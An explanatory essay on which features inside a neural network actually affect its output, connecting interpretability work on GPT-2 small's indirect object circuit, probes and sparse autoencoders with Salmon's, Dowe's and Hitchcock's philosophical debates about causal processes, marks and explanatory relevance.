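# Which features carried through a neural network matter to its output

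## How a neural network carries information from input to output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as a prediction of the next word. It computes the output in stages, called layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These numbers encode many properties of the input. In a language model, these include which words have occurred, whether the subject is plural and whether a name has appeared twice. Only some of these properties affect the output for a given input, and the rest are carried through the layers without affecting it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to distinguish the properties that affect the output from those that don't. Philosophers who explained causation by tracing physical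 processes faced the same difficulty earlier. They had to explain why a billiard ball's momentum sinks the shot but the chalk mark on the ball, which arrives at the same moment, does not.

### The residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use in experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. An activation is any vector that part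 of the network computes while processing a given input.

Each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. If an attention layer receives the vector x and computes y from it, the result is x + y, and the MLP layer then adds to that sum in the same way. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

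The x in x + y is the skip connection, which carries the old vector around the layer unchanged. Whatever the first layer wrote is therefore still part of the sum at the twelfth, unless a component in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancellation in some neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Cancellation would free space in the stream for other uses. The skip connection also means that no component is the only route to the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this complicates any measurement of what a single component contributes.

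Attention heads move information between positions. At each position i, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and then writes a weighted sum of what it finds there:

output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W is a fixed matrix that determines which part of xⱼ the head copies and where in the stream it writes that part. The weights A come from comparing a "query" vector at position i with a "key" vector at position j. Which positions a head reads from is therefore determined separately from what it copies, and an earlier component can redirect the head by changing only its query.

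An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and adds a combination of the results back to the stream. Researchers have found MLP layers harder to understand than attention. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding them, and mostly studied small transformers without MLP layers.

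### Features as directions

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn that a single number in an activation is not guaranteed to stand for one property, and that many features humans can interpret are spread across multiple neurons. This is to be expected in the residual stream, because its individual coordinates have no special status. One could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour.

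Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, given by a vector w of length one. The dot product w · h measures how strongly the activation h points in that direction. For example, an activation might be the sum of twice the "plural subject" direction, once the "name already seen" direction, and several hundred other terms. Because the activation carries many features at once, an experimenter who swaps the whole activation swaps all of them.

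In a space of d dimensions at most d directions can be perpendicular to each other, and perpendicular features do not interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can nonetheless represent more features than they have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. This is superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours and two neurons, and three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Put the three directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. In the toy model, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sets out in formulas, the network recovers the features by taking dot products with the activation and setting negative results to zero. (The model also has an adjustable offset, taken here as zero.)

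- If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The network recovers 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If the first two are active together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The network recovers both features at half their true strength.

The arrangement works well as long as the features are rarely active at the same time. It is uncertain how far this result carries over from toy networks to large ones, as *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges. Some features also seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

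A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It approximates each activation h as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., where the directions dᵢ come from a large learned dictionary and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. A standard one for GPT-2 small has 24,576 directions for a stream of 768 dimensions. The training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, so the dictionary can include a direction even if the network's output doesn't depend on it.

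### The indirect object task

Much of the argument about which features matter has relied on one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

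A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that the model does roughly this. They worked backwards from the logits, replacing the outputs of heads with values from sentences about three unrelated names and watching the logit difference, and they assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to seven groups. In the order in which the information flows, the groups work like this:

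- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They put most of their attention on the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is a repeat, along with where it stood before.
- Induction heads supply the same signal by a longer route. Previous token heads first copy information about "John" onto the token that follows it, and the induction heads, at the second "John", pick out that token.
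- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They fetch the signal from the second "John" and change the queries of the name mover heads, which lowers the attention those heads give to "John".
- Name mover heads also act at the last token. With "John" suppressed, their attention falls mostly on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.
- Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.
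- Backup name mover heads mostly do something else, but copy the right name when the name movers are out of action. After Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The duplicate token and induction heads could be passing on which name was repeated or where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two features in one experiment and found that position accounted for nearly all of the effect on the logit difference. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. With outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that drop.

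The task has since become a standard test case. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) treat it as canonical in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for this kind of analysis, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier studies that used it. The 2022 account is detailed but incomplete, though. With every head outside the 26 held at its average output, the remaining circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers in their main experiments, and a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

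Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. When they restored a selection of the omitted heads, agreement on errors rose to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Some of what determines the model's answer evidently lies outside the circuit.

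### Decodable, transmitted, relevant

A feature can be decodable, transmitted or relevant, and these three properties are easy to confuse. A feature is decodable from an activation if researchers can recover it from the activation's values, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The network transmits the feature if a change to it at one layer is still present at a later layer. The feature is relevant if changing only that feature would change the output.

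Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates: p, which is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, and c, which is 1 if the sentence starts with a capital letter and 0 otherwise. No layer alters either, so the skip connection carries both intact to the last layer, and a probe can recover each perfectly at every layer. The final logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 4p − 2. Changing p from 0 to 1 therefore raises this difference from −2 to 2, while changing c has no effect.

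Real networks offer many similar cases, though few are as clear. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that separate GPT-2 small's failures on the indirect object task from its successes. They counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, which is a stricter test than comparing two names. The best feature, whose automatic label was about cryptographic keys, was active on 42 of 61 failures and 3 of 239 successes. It responds to the phrase "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where John hands over the keys. Yet when they removed the feature, accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. So the wording matters to the output, but this feature alone does not account for its effect.

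If removing a feature doesn't reduce accuracy, the network may still use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies tiny transformers trained to close nested brackets. A probe could read off the nesting depth fairly well (a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Further interventions in the paper nevertheless suggest that the depth and distance directions help to compute where the attention goes.

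A feature can also affect the output even when a probe decodes it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it predicts the count. In the middle layers, a probe recovers the total count from an object's patch only poorly, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count can flip the prediction. In the final layers, the probe is over 90% accurate, but the swap has no effect. They tentatively suggest that attention has by then stopped moving the count from the patches to the summary token, so the count can be decoded from the patches but no longer influences the prediction.

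Even a probe that finds a relevant direction may get its accuracy from parts of that direction that have little effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction found by a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. That gap isn't very surprising, since the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. I put more weight on the finding that the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as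 the shared ones did, but changed the answer less.

Decodability is a correlation between an activation and a property, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that it supports no stronger claim. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing the refusal. Showing that a feature is transmitted to later layers adds only limited evidence, because the skip connection preserves relevant and irrelevant features alike by default. Other evidence is needed to show that the output depends on one particular feature rather than on something else the same activation carries.

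## Causal processes and the marks they transmit

A feature can appear in successive layers because the network passes it along or because each layer computes it again. Philosophers of causation drew a similar distinction for physical objects. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, put it at the centre of his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had looked for the connection between causes and effects and found only one event following another. Salmon answered that the connection is a physical process running from the cause to the effect, such as a ball in flight or a pulse of light.

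### Processes and pseudoprocesses

For Salmon, a process is anything that keeps a fairly constant character along a continuous path through space and time. Some processes in this sense carry no causal influence. His standard example, repeated in *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994), is a rotating spotlight at the centre of a circular building. A pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process. The bright spot that travels around the wall is a pseudoprocess, because fresh light from the lamp produces the spot at each place, and the spot at one place does nothing to produce the spot at the next.

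Physics needs this distinction because, according to special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, yet a spotlight turning fast enough would sweep its spot across a distant enough wall faster than light. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, explains that this breaks no law because nobody could use the spot to send a message from one part of the wall to another. If a filter dims the spot at one place, the spot returns to full brightness as soon as it moves on.

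Salmon turned this into a test of whether a process keeps a mark made on it, an idea he took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A red filter in the path of the pulse turns it red from there to the wall, while a filter held against the wall turns the spot red only there. *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots* (Pruss, 2007) gives the example of dye in a river, which colours the water downstream.

### The mark-transmission condition

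Salmon's 1984 condition concerns a process P, a characteristic Q of that process (being white, for example), and two points A and B on its path. P transmits a mark from A to B if all of the following hold:

- **Without interactions, P would have kept Q from A to B.** Salmon needed this clause because of a case that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright put to him. A filter at the wall turns the spot red, but a few nanoseconds earlier someone has fitted a red lens to the lamp. The spot stays red as it moves on, and nobody has to touch it again. But it would have turned red anyway, so the filter's mark has not travelled anywhere.
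- **A single local interaction at A changes Q into something else, Q′.** This change is the mark. The clause is there to exclude changes at the source, such as colouring the lamp, which alters the spot everywhere.
- **P has Q′ at B and at every stage in between.** Salmon called this the "at-at" theory of transmission. To transmit a mark is just to have it at each point at the right time, with no hidden power pushing it along.
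- **Nothing intervenes again between A and B.** Otherwise someone could run beside the wall holding the filter over the spot, and the spot would pass.

A causal process is one that *can* transmit a mark, even if it isn't carrying one. Any mark will do, so chalk on a billiard ball qualifies the ball as a causal process just as well as its momentum does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* adds the philosopher Elliott Sober's correction that the condition must read "if and only if", because Salmon wanted it to rule out pseudoprocesses as well as identify causal ones.

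Processes can also change one another through causal interactions, in which two processes meet and each changes in a way that lasts and would not have happened without the meeting. When two cars collide, for example, both drive off with bent fenders. Two beams of light that cross distort each other where they meet but continue unchanged afterwards, so Salmon did not count this as an interaction. His account of marks depends on his account of interactions, because marking a process means interacting with it.

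### Two shadows and the conserved-quantity theory

In 1989 the philosopher Philip Kitcher described a shadow that passes the test and so seems to transmit a mark, although shadows are textbook pseudoprocesses. A vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow. Someone throws a projectile so that it lands on the edge of the shadow and moves along at the same speed. The shadow's outline changes at once and stays changed.

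The condition also excludes processes it should include. Sound waves, for example, exist only through continual interaction with the air, so they have no character that they would keep "without interactions". More generally, Kitcher argued that Salmon's theory relies on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise, to explain causation, and that the processes are dispensable. He also doubted that experiments could settle the counterfactuals as easily as Salmon supposed.

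Salmon gave up the mark criterion as a definition, though he kept marking as a practical way to trace processes, as with radioactive tracers. He replaced the definition with Phil Dowe's 1992 theory, which is based on conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total in a closed system does not change. In this theory, a causal process is the path of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction is a meeting of such paths in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity. Suppose a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same moment. The flying glass has far more momentum than the molecule could have supplied, and about as much as the ball lost. We can therefore conclude that the ball broke the window without working out what would have happened in its absence.

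Salmon required a causal process to transmit a quantity such as energy, which means having a fixed amount of it at every stage without exchanging any along the way. He thought that merely possessing the quantity was not enough, because the patches of wall under a moving spot of light possess energy one after another, but only while the lamp keeps supplying it. Dowe (1995), in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*, defended possession as sufficient, arguing that the succession of lit patches is not a single object. Salmon replied that this relies on an unexplained notion of what makes something the same object over time.

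Hitchcock then gave a counterexample to the new theory. A shadow of constant size moves across a metal plate that has electric charge spread evenly over it. The shaded region always contains the same amount of charge, and the shadow interacts with nothing. By Salmon's definitions, the shadow therefore transmits charge and is a causal process.

Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, answered that the charge belongs to the plate. He saw that a critic could rephrase the example in terms of whichever part of the plate is in shadow, so he added a principle that follows from conservation. When two processes that each have a conserved quantity cross, the region where they cross must contain the sum of their amounts. Suppose each shadow-sized patch of the plate holds 5 units of charge. If the shadow carried 5 units of its own, the patch would hold 10 while the shadow covered it. The patch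 holds 5 units throughout, so the shadow carries no charge.

This deals with Hitchcock's case, but the philosopher Sungho Choi found another counterexample. Suppose the charge is twice as dense on one side of a line across the plate. As the shadow crosses the line, the charge in the shaded region changes, so Salmon's definition counts the crossing as a causal interaction even though nothing has acted on anything.

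Each criterion correctly classifies the shadow that causes trouble for the other. If someone adds charge to the plate where the shadow falls, the extra charge stays behind when the shadow moves on, so the shadow fails the mark test and doesn't count as a causal process. Kitcher's shadow doesn't count as one under Dowe's theory, because its outline is not a conserved quantity. Hitchcock suggested using conserved quantities alongside mark transmission rather than in place of it, with both as guides to recognising causal processes and neither as a definition. That seems a sensible reading of the exchange, and it leaves open which guide is more useful for a system that isn't a moving body or a beam of light.

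### Marking an activation

Salmon, Dowe and their critics developed these ideas for physical processes. The applications to neural networks in the rest of this section are the author's own reasoning.

The process here is the residual stream at one token position as it passes from layer to layer. A mark is a small change to the activation at one layer, such as adding a little of one feature's direction. The network transmits the mark if it still appears in later layers without further intervention.

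Salmon's first clause needs adjusting because the stream would not stay uniform if left alone. Every layer writes to it, much as the air continually acts on a sound wave. To account for this, we can run the network twice on the same input, once with the mark and once without, and look at the difference between the runs. For example, the mark might raise the feature's strength from 3 to 3.5.

- If the next layer adds 2 in both runs, the strengths become 5 and 5.5. The activation has changed, but the difference is still 0.5, so the layer has transmitted the mark.
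- If the next layer instead reads the feature and writes its negative, both strengths become 0. The layer has erased the mark.

This comparison also handles Cartwright's case, since anything that would have happened anyway happens in both runs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. And it makes the counterfactuals much less troublesome than they were for Salmon, because a network is a fixed function and a researcher can repeat the computation exactly with one number changed, whereas nobody can replay a baseball's flight with only a scuff added to its surface.

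Kitcher's shadow example is also a much weaker objection here. His projectile goes on distorting the shadow because it stays in place. A researcher who changes one activation once, without changing the weights, leaves nothing in place, so any later difference between the runs must be a consequence of that change. Adding the vector again at every layer would be different, because the researcher would keep renewing the mark, like someone running beside the wall with the filter.

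A mark that disappears is weaker evidence than one that is transmitted. Salmon's criterion concerns what a process *can* transmit, so one failed mark does not establish that a route cannot transmit others. For example, suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is −5 and the mark raises it to −4, the output is zero with or without the mark. A mark of 6 would raise the input to 1 and change the output.

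The conserved-quantity theory does not apply to neural networks in the same way. The computer that runs the network obeys the laws of conservation of energy and charge, but these laws describe the chips, not the activations. Two machines can use very different amounts of energy to compute the same activation. A memory cell that holds part of one activation may hold part of an unrelated one a moment later.

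Activations also don't behave like conserved quantities such as electric charge, which has to leave one place to arrive at another. When twelve attention heads read the same vector from the residual stream, each gets the whole vector and the stream keeps it too. When one component writes 3 along a direction and another writes −3, the two cancel without the 3 moving anywhere else.

A quantity defined so that its total stays constant from layer to layer, as some attribution methods require of their scores, would lack the independent support that physics gives to charge. The philosopher John Norton has warned that anyone free to invent conserved quantities can make any process count as causal.

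Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory of causation, and the conserved-quantity theory to an earlier physicalist one by David Fair, who analysed causation as a transfer of energy. This was a criticism, since it implies that Salmon and Dowe offered nothing new. But if it is right, it also explains why only the mark theory applies to computation. There is a definite fact about what would happen in a network if an activation were different, and that fact is the same whatever hardware the network runs on.

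### The same property computed twice

The network counterpart of the spot on the wall is a property that two layers each compute separately from the input. For example, a prompt might contain two names, u and v, each coded as 0 for John or 1 for Mary. The first layer computes s₁, which is 1 if the names match and 0 if they don't. The second layer does not use s₁. It computes the same value again, as s₂, from u and v, which the skip connection has preserved. A probe after either layer can therefore detect with perfect accuracy whether the names match.

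| Run | u | v | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s₁ set to 0 after the first layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second name changed in the input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting s₁ to 0 leaves s₂ at 1, so s₂ did not come from s₁. Changing the second name alters both, just as colouring the lamp alters the spot everywhere on the wall. A researcher who varied only the input would see s₁ and s₂ change together and might conclude that the first layer passes the property to the second. Salmon's requirement of a local change prevents this mistake, because the researcher must make the change at the first layer rather than at the source.

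The residual stream complicates the comparison with the spot on the wall, because the skip connection also carries s₁ forward. After the second layer, the stream contains both the altered copy, s₁, and the fresh one, s₂. A probe trained there on unaltered runs could rely on s₁, s₂ or their average, and in the second run it would output 0, 1 or ½ respectively. The network transmits the mark along the direction of s₁ but not along that of s₂, so whether it "transmits the property" has no single answer. If the output depends only on s₂, then whether the names match affects the output, but the first layer's copy does not.

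GPT-2 small may contain something close to this, since its duplicate token heads and induction heads both signal a repeated name in the indirect object identification task. Finding the signal in the residual stream after both groups have written to it would not show that the later group received it from the earlier one.

### Absences

Process theories have more trouble when the cause is something that did not happen. A plant dies because its owner didn't water it. No process runs from the missing water to the dead plant, and whatever the owner did instead had no connection to the plant either. Jonathan Schaffer has argued that such cases are genuine causation. If so, causation does not require a physical connection, and Salmon and Dowe were wrong about what it is. Prevention raises the same problem, because the effect is an event that never took place.

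Dowe's reply, set out in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, is that these cases are not causation but a close relative, which he calls quasi-causation. It consists of claims about what would have caused what:

- Not throwing a rock quasi-causes a window to stay whole if throwing it would have caused the window to break.
- Blowing up a terrorist's van prevents an attack if the explosion interacts with a process already under way, and that process would otherwise have caused the attack.
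- Failing to blow up the van quasi-causes the attack if the process did cause the attack, and blowing up the van would have prevented it.

Dowe mainly argues that intuition cannot settle the matter. People readily say that someone who fails to pass on a warning caused an attack. They are much less willing to say that someone caused the deaths of penguins by not flying to the Antarctic to stop a shark, though most theories of causation have to treat the two cases alike. Even holding a person's head under water is quasi-causation on his account, since the water kills by keeping oxygen out. Dowe thinks people confuse causation with quasi-causation because the two are hard to tell apart in practice and both support explanations, predictions and plans.

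According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffer uses this last point against Dowe, arguing that if quasi-causation does everything in explanation and decision that people want from causation, it better deserves to be called causation. He also objects that Dowe defines quasi-causation by what would be causation in situations that never arise, whereas the conserved-quantity theory covers only the actual world.

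The problem arises in a network when a silent neuron decides the output while adding nothing to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron has output n, which is never negative, and the final logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2 − 5n. On a certain input n is 0, so the logit of "are" is higher by 2. If n had been 1, the difference would have been −3 and the logit of "is" would have been higher. An experimenter could send a mark from the neuron to the output by raising n to 0.1, so this route can transmit something, even though it transmits nothing on this input.

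Dowe's definition of omission fits the case closely, because other components caused the network to favour "are" and the neuron would have prevented this if it had fired. The indirect object task seems to involve prevention on a larger scale. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name mover heads would have copied more information about "John" to the last position. On either metaphysical view, a researcher who looked only for what components transmit would miss some of what the output depends on.

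A silent neuron is also probably not an absence in the way an unthrown rock is. Salmon required a causal process to transmit a *nonzero* amount of its quantity. A reviewer pointed out that one could define "electric charge plus seventeen", which even a shadow would have. Salmon replied that the invented quantity has no natural zero, whereas charge does, since an uncharged object neither attracts nor repels anything electrically.

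Activations have no such protection. If we define m as n + 1 and adjust the later weights to match, the logit difference becomes 7 − 5m. The network computes the same function, but the neuron that previously output 0 now outputs 1. Whether the neuron transmits something or omits something therefore depends on how the network is written down, but the effect of changing its value does not, since raising it by 1 lowers the logit difference by 5 in both versions.

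## Why tracing a process does not show which of its properties matter

Even with a perfect test for causal processes, one that admitted every ball and sound wave and excluded every shadow, Salmon could not have explained why a billiard ball's momentum, rather than the chalk on it, sinks the shot. Hitchcock raised this objection in 1995. It was awkward for Salmon, who had turned to causal processes because an older theory of explanation could not exclude irrelevant facts.

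### Salt, spells and birth control pills

The older theory was Carl Hempel's. Hempel held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature together with the conditions at the time. Two examples caused trouble for him:

- The philosopher Henry Kyburg imagined someone casting a "dissolving spell" on a sample of table salt. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, this sample is under the spell, and therefore it dissolves.
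- Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, and therefore Jones avoids it.

Both deductions are valid and have true premises, but neither explains its conclusion, since salt dissolves without a spell and men don't become pregnant whether or not they take the pills. Salmon first tried to exclude such cases with statistics. On this approach, the pills are irrelevant because taking them doesn't change a man's probability of becoming pregnant. By 1984 he had decided that statistics alone could not explain an event, because relevance is causal. He proposed that an explanation should show how the event fits into a network of causal processes and interactions.

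Hitchcock asked whether this causal network leaves out the spell and the pills. If the witch stays on the other side of the room, perhaps it leaves out the spell. But if she taps the salt with a wand, the wand and the salt interact, and Jones certainly interacts with the pills he swallows. Both irrelevant factors are then part of the causal history.

### The chalk and the momentum

Salt and human bodies are complicated, so Hitchcock made the point again with a game of pool. A player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, which picks up a blue spot along with its momentum. The cue ball hits the eight ball, and the eight ball drops into the corner pocket. One could give a silly explanation in Hempel's style by citing the momentum, the blue spot and the "law" that objects with blue spots conserve their momentum. Salmon's network contains the cue striking the cue ball, the cue ball rolling, the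 collision, and the eight ball rolling. Hitchcock's argument that this is no better runs as follows:

1. Relevance is a relation between properties, not between regions of space and time. The momentum and the blue spot travel in the same ball along the same path, yet only the momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ends up.
2. Salmon's explanation does not cite these properties. The only thing it attributes to the cue ball is that it is a causal process.
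3. Either property is enough to make it one, because any transmitted mark will do. The ball got both the blue spot and the momentum from the cue, and it kept the spot and nearly all of the momentum as it rolled.
4. Salmon's explanation would therefore be the same if the chalk had mattered and the momentum had not, so it cannot be what distinguishes them.

The third step rules out the defence that the relevant properties are whichever ones qualify the ball as a causal process, because the chalk also qualifies it as one.

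In Salmon's theory, calling the ball a causal process means claiming that some of its later properties depend on some of its earlier ones, but an explanation needs to specify which depend on which. Hitchcock noticed that our judgments of relevance closely follow our judgments about what would have happened otherwise. The eight ball would have gone in without the blue spot, and the salt would have dissolved without the spell, so we judge the spot and the spell irrelevant. He concluded only that any good account of relevance must roughly resemble counterfactual dependence, not that relevance is counterfactual dependence. Judgments based on statistics lead to the same verdicts in ordinary cases, so the examples can't show whether the counterfactual or the statistical judgments are more basic.

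### Why conserved quantities do not help

By the time Hitchcock wrote, Salmon had replaced marks with conserved quantities. This excludes the blue chalk mark, since blueness is not conserved, but the problem remains. The cue ball also transmits angular momentum and electric charge, and neither affects where the eight ball ends up in the straight shot Hitchcock describes. Even if an explanation may list every quantity the ball transmits, the list does not show that linear momentum is the one that matters. Pool is also the kind of case that suits Salmon's theory best. Nobody has much idea how to explain Jones's failure to become pregnant by listing the conserved quantities in his pills.

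A more selective list of quantities would not solve this either, because the same quantity can be relevant to one outcome and irrelevant to another. Angular momentum makes no difference to the straight shot, but Salmon mentions that spinning balls follow curved paths through the air. The chalk is irrelevant to where the eight ball goes, but if the ball comes out of the pocket with a blue smudge on it, the chalk explains the smudge. Examining the property or the ball is therefore not enough to show whether the property matters, because that also depends on the outcome.

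Hitchcock compared Salmon's position with that of seventeenth-century philosophers such as Descartes, who hoped to explain all physical phenomena by the size, shape, position and motion of bodies. Their theory was attractive because it used so few ingredients, but it failed because those ingredients were too few. Salmon's network similarly marks out an intricate region of space and time that contains the causes, without specifying what about that region produced the outcome.

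### Salmon's reply

Salmon conceded the main point in his 1997 reply, writing that "the criticism is sound." He compared his network of processes and interactions to a diagram of a telephone network, which shows the lines and connections but not the messages people send over them. He disputed a detail of the history, noting that some early mechanical philosophers had included mass among the basic properties of bodies. This allowed them to define momentum, and Newton used the result to explain a great deal. Salmon thought his own network needed a similar addition. Conserved quantities were a start, since they identify a kind of thing that processes transmit.

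Interpretability researchers can face the same problem. Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John, but the map alone did not show whether the heads were passing on a name or a position.

Salmon also defended the diagram as a way to eliminate factors that were not in the right place at the right time. In one of his examples, which he credits to Ellis Crasnow, a businesswoman usually gets to her office at nine and makes herself instant coffee. On days when she takes an earlier bus and arrives at eight, fresh coffee is waiting and a colleague from another site is there to meet her. Taking the early bus is correlated with both, so it looks statistically like their common cause. But no process connects her bus ride to coffee brewed before she arrived. The actual common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before. The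 diagram also helps in cases of preemption, as when a stray bullet breaks a window just before a baseball would have. It helps with John Jones too, because he has no ovaries or uterus in which the processes that lead to pregnancy could meet.

In other cases, we need statistics to rule out processes that the diagram includes. When a baseball breaks a window, air molecules and the sound of the players' shouts are also hitting the glass. All of these are causal processes that reach the window at the right time. We dismiss the air and the shouts because windows very rarely break when only air and shouts hit them.

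Salmon concluded that an explanation needs both a connecting causal process and statistical relevance, and that neither explains anything without the other. He admitted that he had virtually neglected the second half of this. His test for statistical relevance compares two probabilities:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C)

Here A is the background conditions, C is the suspected factor and B is the outcome. If B never happens without C under conditions A, and B happened under those conditions, then it would not have happened without C. Salmon therefore regarded such a counterfactual as a limiting case of statistical relevance. He accepted it where a controlled experiment could test it, but he did not want to base causation on intuitions about which imaginary worlds are closest to ours.

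This is a good reply as far as it goes, but the two requirements do very different jobs. The chalk and the momentum travel in the same ball, so if a process connects one of them to the eight ball, it connects the other too. Only the statistics can separate them, and whether they succeed depends on what goes into A. Suppose chalk stops the cue from slipping, so that 80 of every 100 shots with a chalked cue give the ball the right momentum, compared with 50 of every 100 without chalk. Suppose also that the eight ball goes in if and only if the momentum is right. Then:

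- If A contains nothing about momentum, the probability of sinking the shot is 0.8 with a blue spot on the ball and 0.5 without one. The spot is statistically relevant, and a process connects it to the eight ball, so it meets both requirements.
- If A specifies that the ball has the right momentum, the probability is 1 with the spot and 1 without it. The spot is irrelevant.

Salmon knew about this difficulty. He required the group of cases being compared to be homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would divide it into subgroups with different probabilities. He thought empirical research should determine whether a group is homogeneous, but someone who has not thought of momentum will not know to divide the shots by it.

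### What would have happened otherwise

In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, a review of Salmon's 1984 book, the philosopher Woodward had noticed a related gap: a description of an event's actual causal history leaves out whether other possible histories would have led to a similar result. For example, it is true but trivial that a gas consists of colliding molecules, and following each one would be impossible. Physicists instead make general assumptions about the molecules' speeds and forces and derive how the gas behaves as a whole. The best such explanations show that a great many different starting arrangements would have ended the same way.

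Neural networks show this more clearly than gases do, because a researcher can record every number a network computes on its way from a prompt to the next word. The record contains every feature, relevant or irrelevant, but does not show which are which.

Woodward's own proposal, which he had been developing since the 1970s, is that an explanation must help to answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. It "locates its explanandum within a space of alternative possibilities" (Woodward 1997), where the explanandum is whatever needs explaining, and shows how the conditions it cites determine which possibility comes about. Laws written as equations do this well. For example, Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges at any distance, so anyone who uses it to explain the actual force can also work out that doubling the distance would have cut the force to a quarter.

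The requirement explains what is wrong with the blue-spot "law". As Hitchcock observes, citing the spot falsely suggests that the player would have missed if the ball had been clean. Citing the momentum gives correct answers, such as that the eight ball would have stopped short of the pocket if she had hit the ball much more softly.

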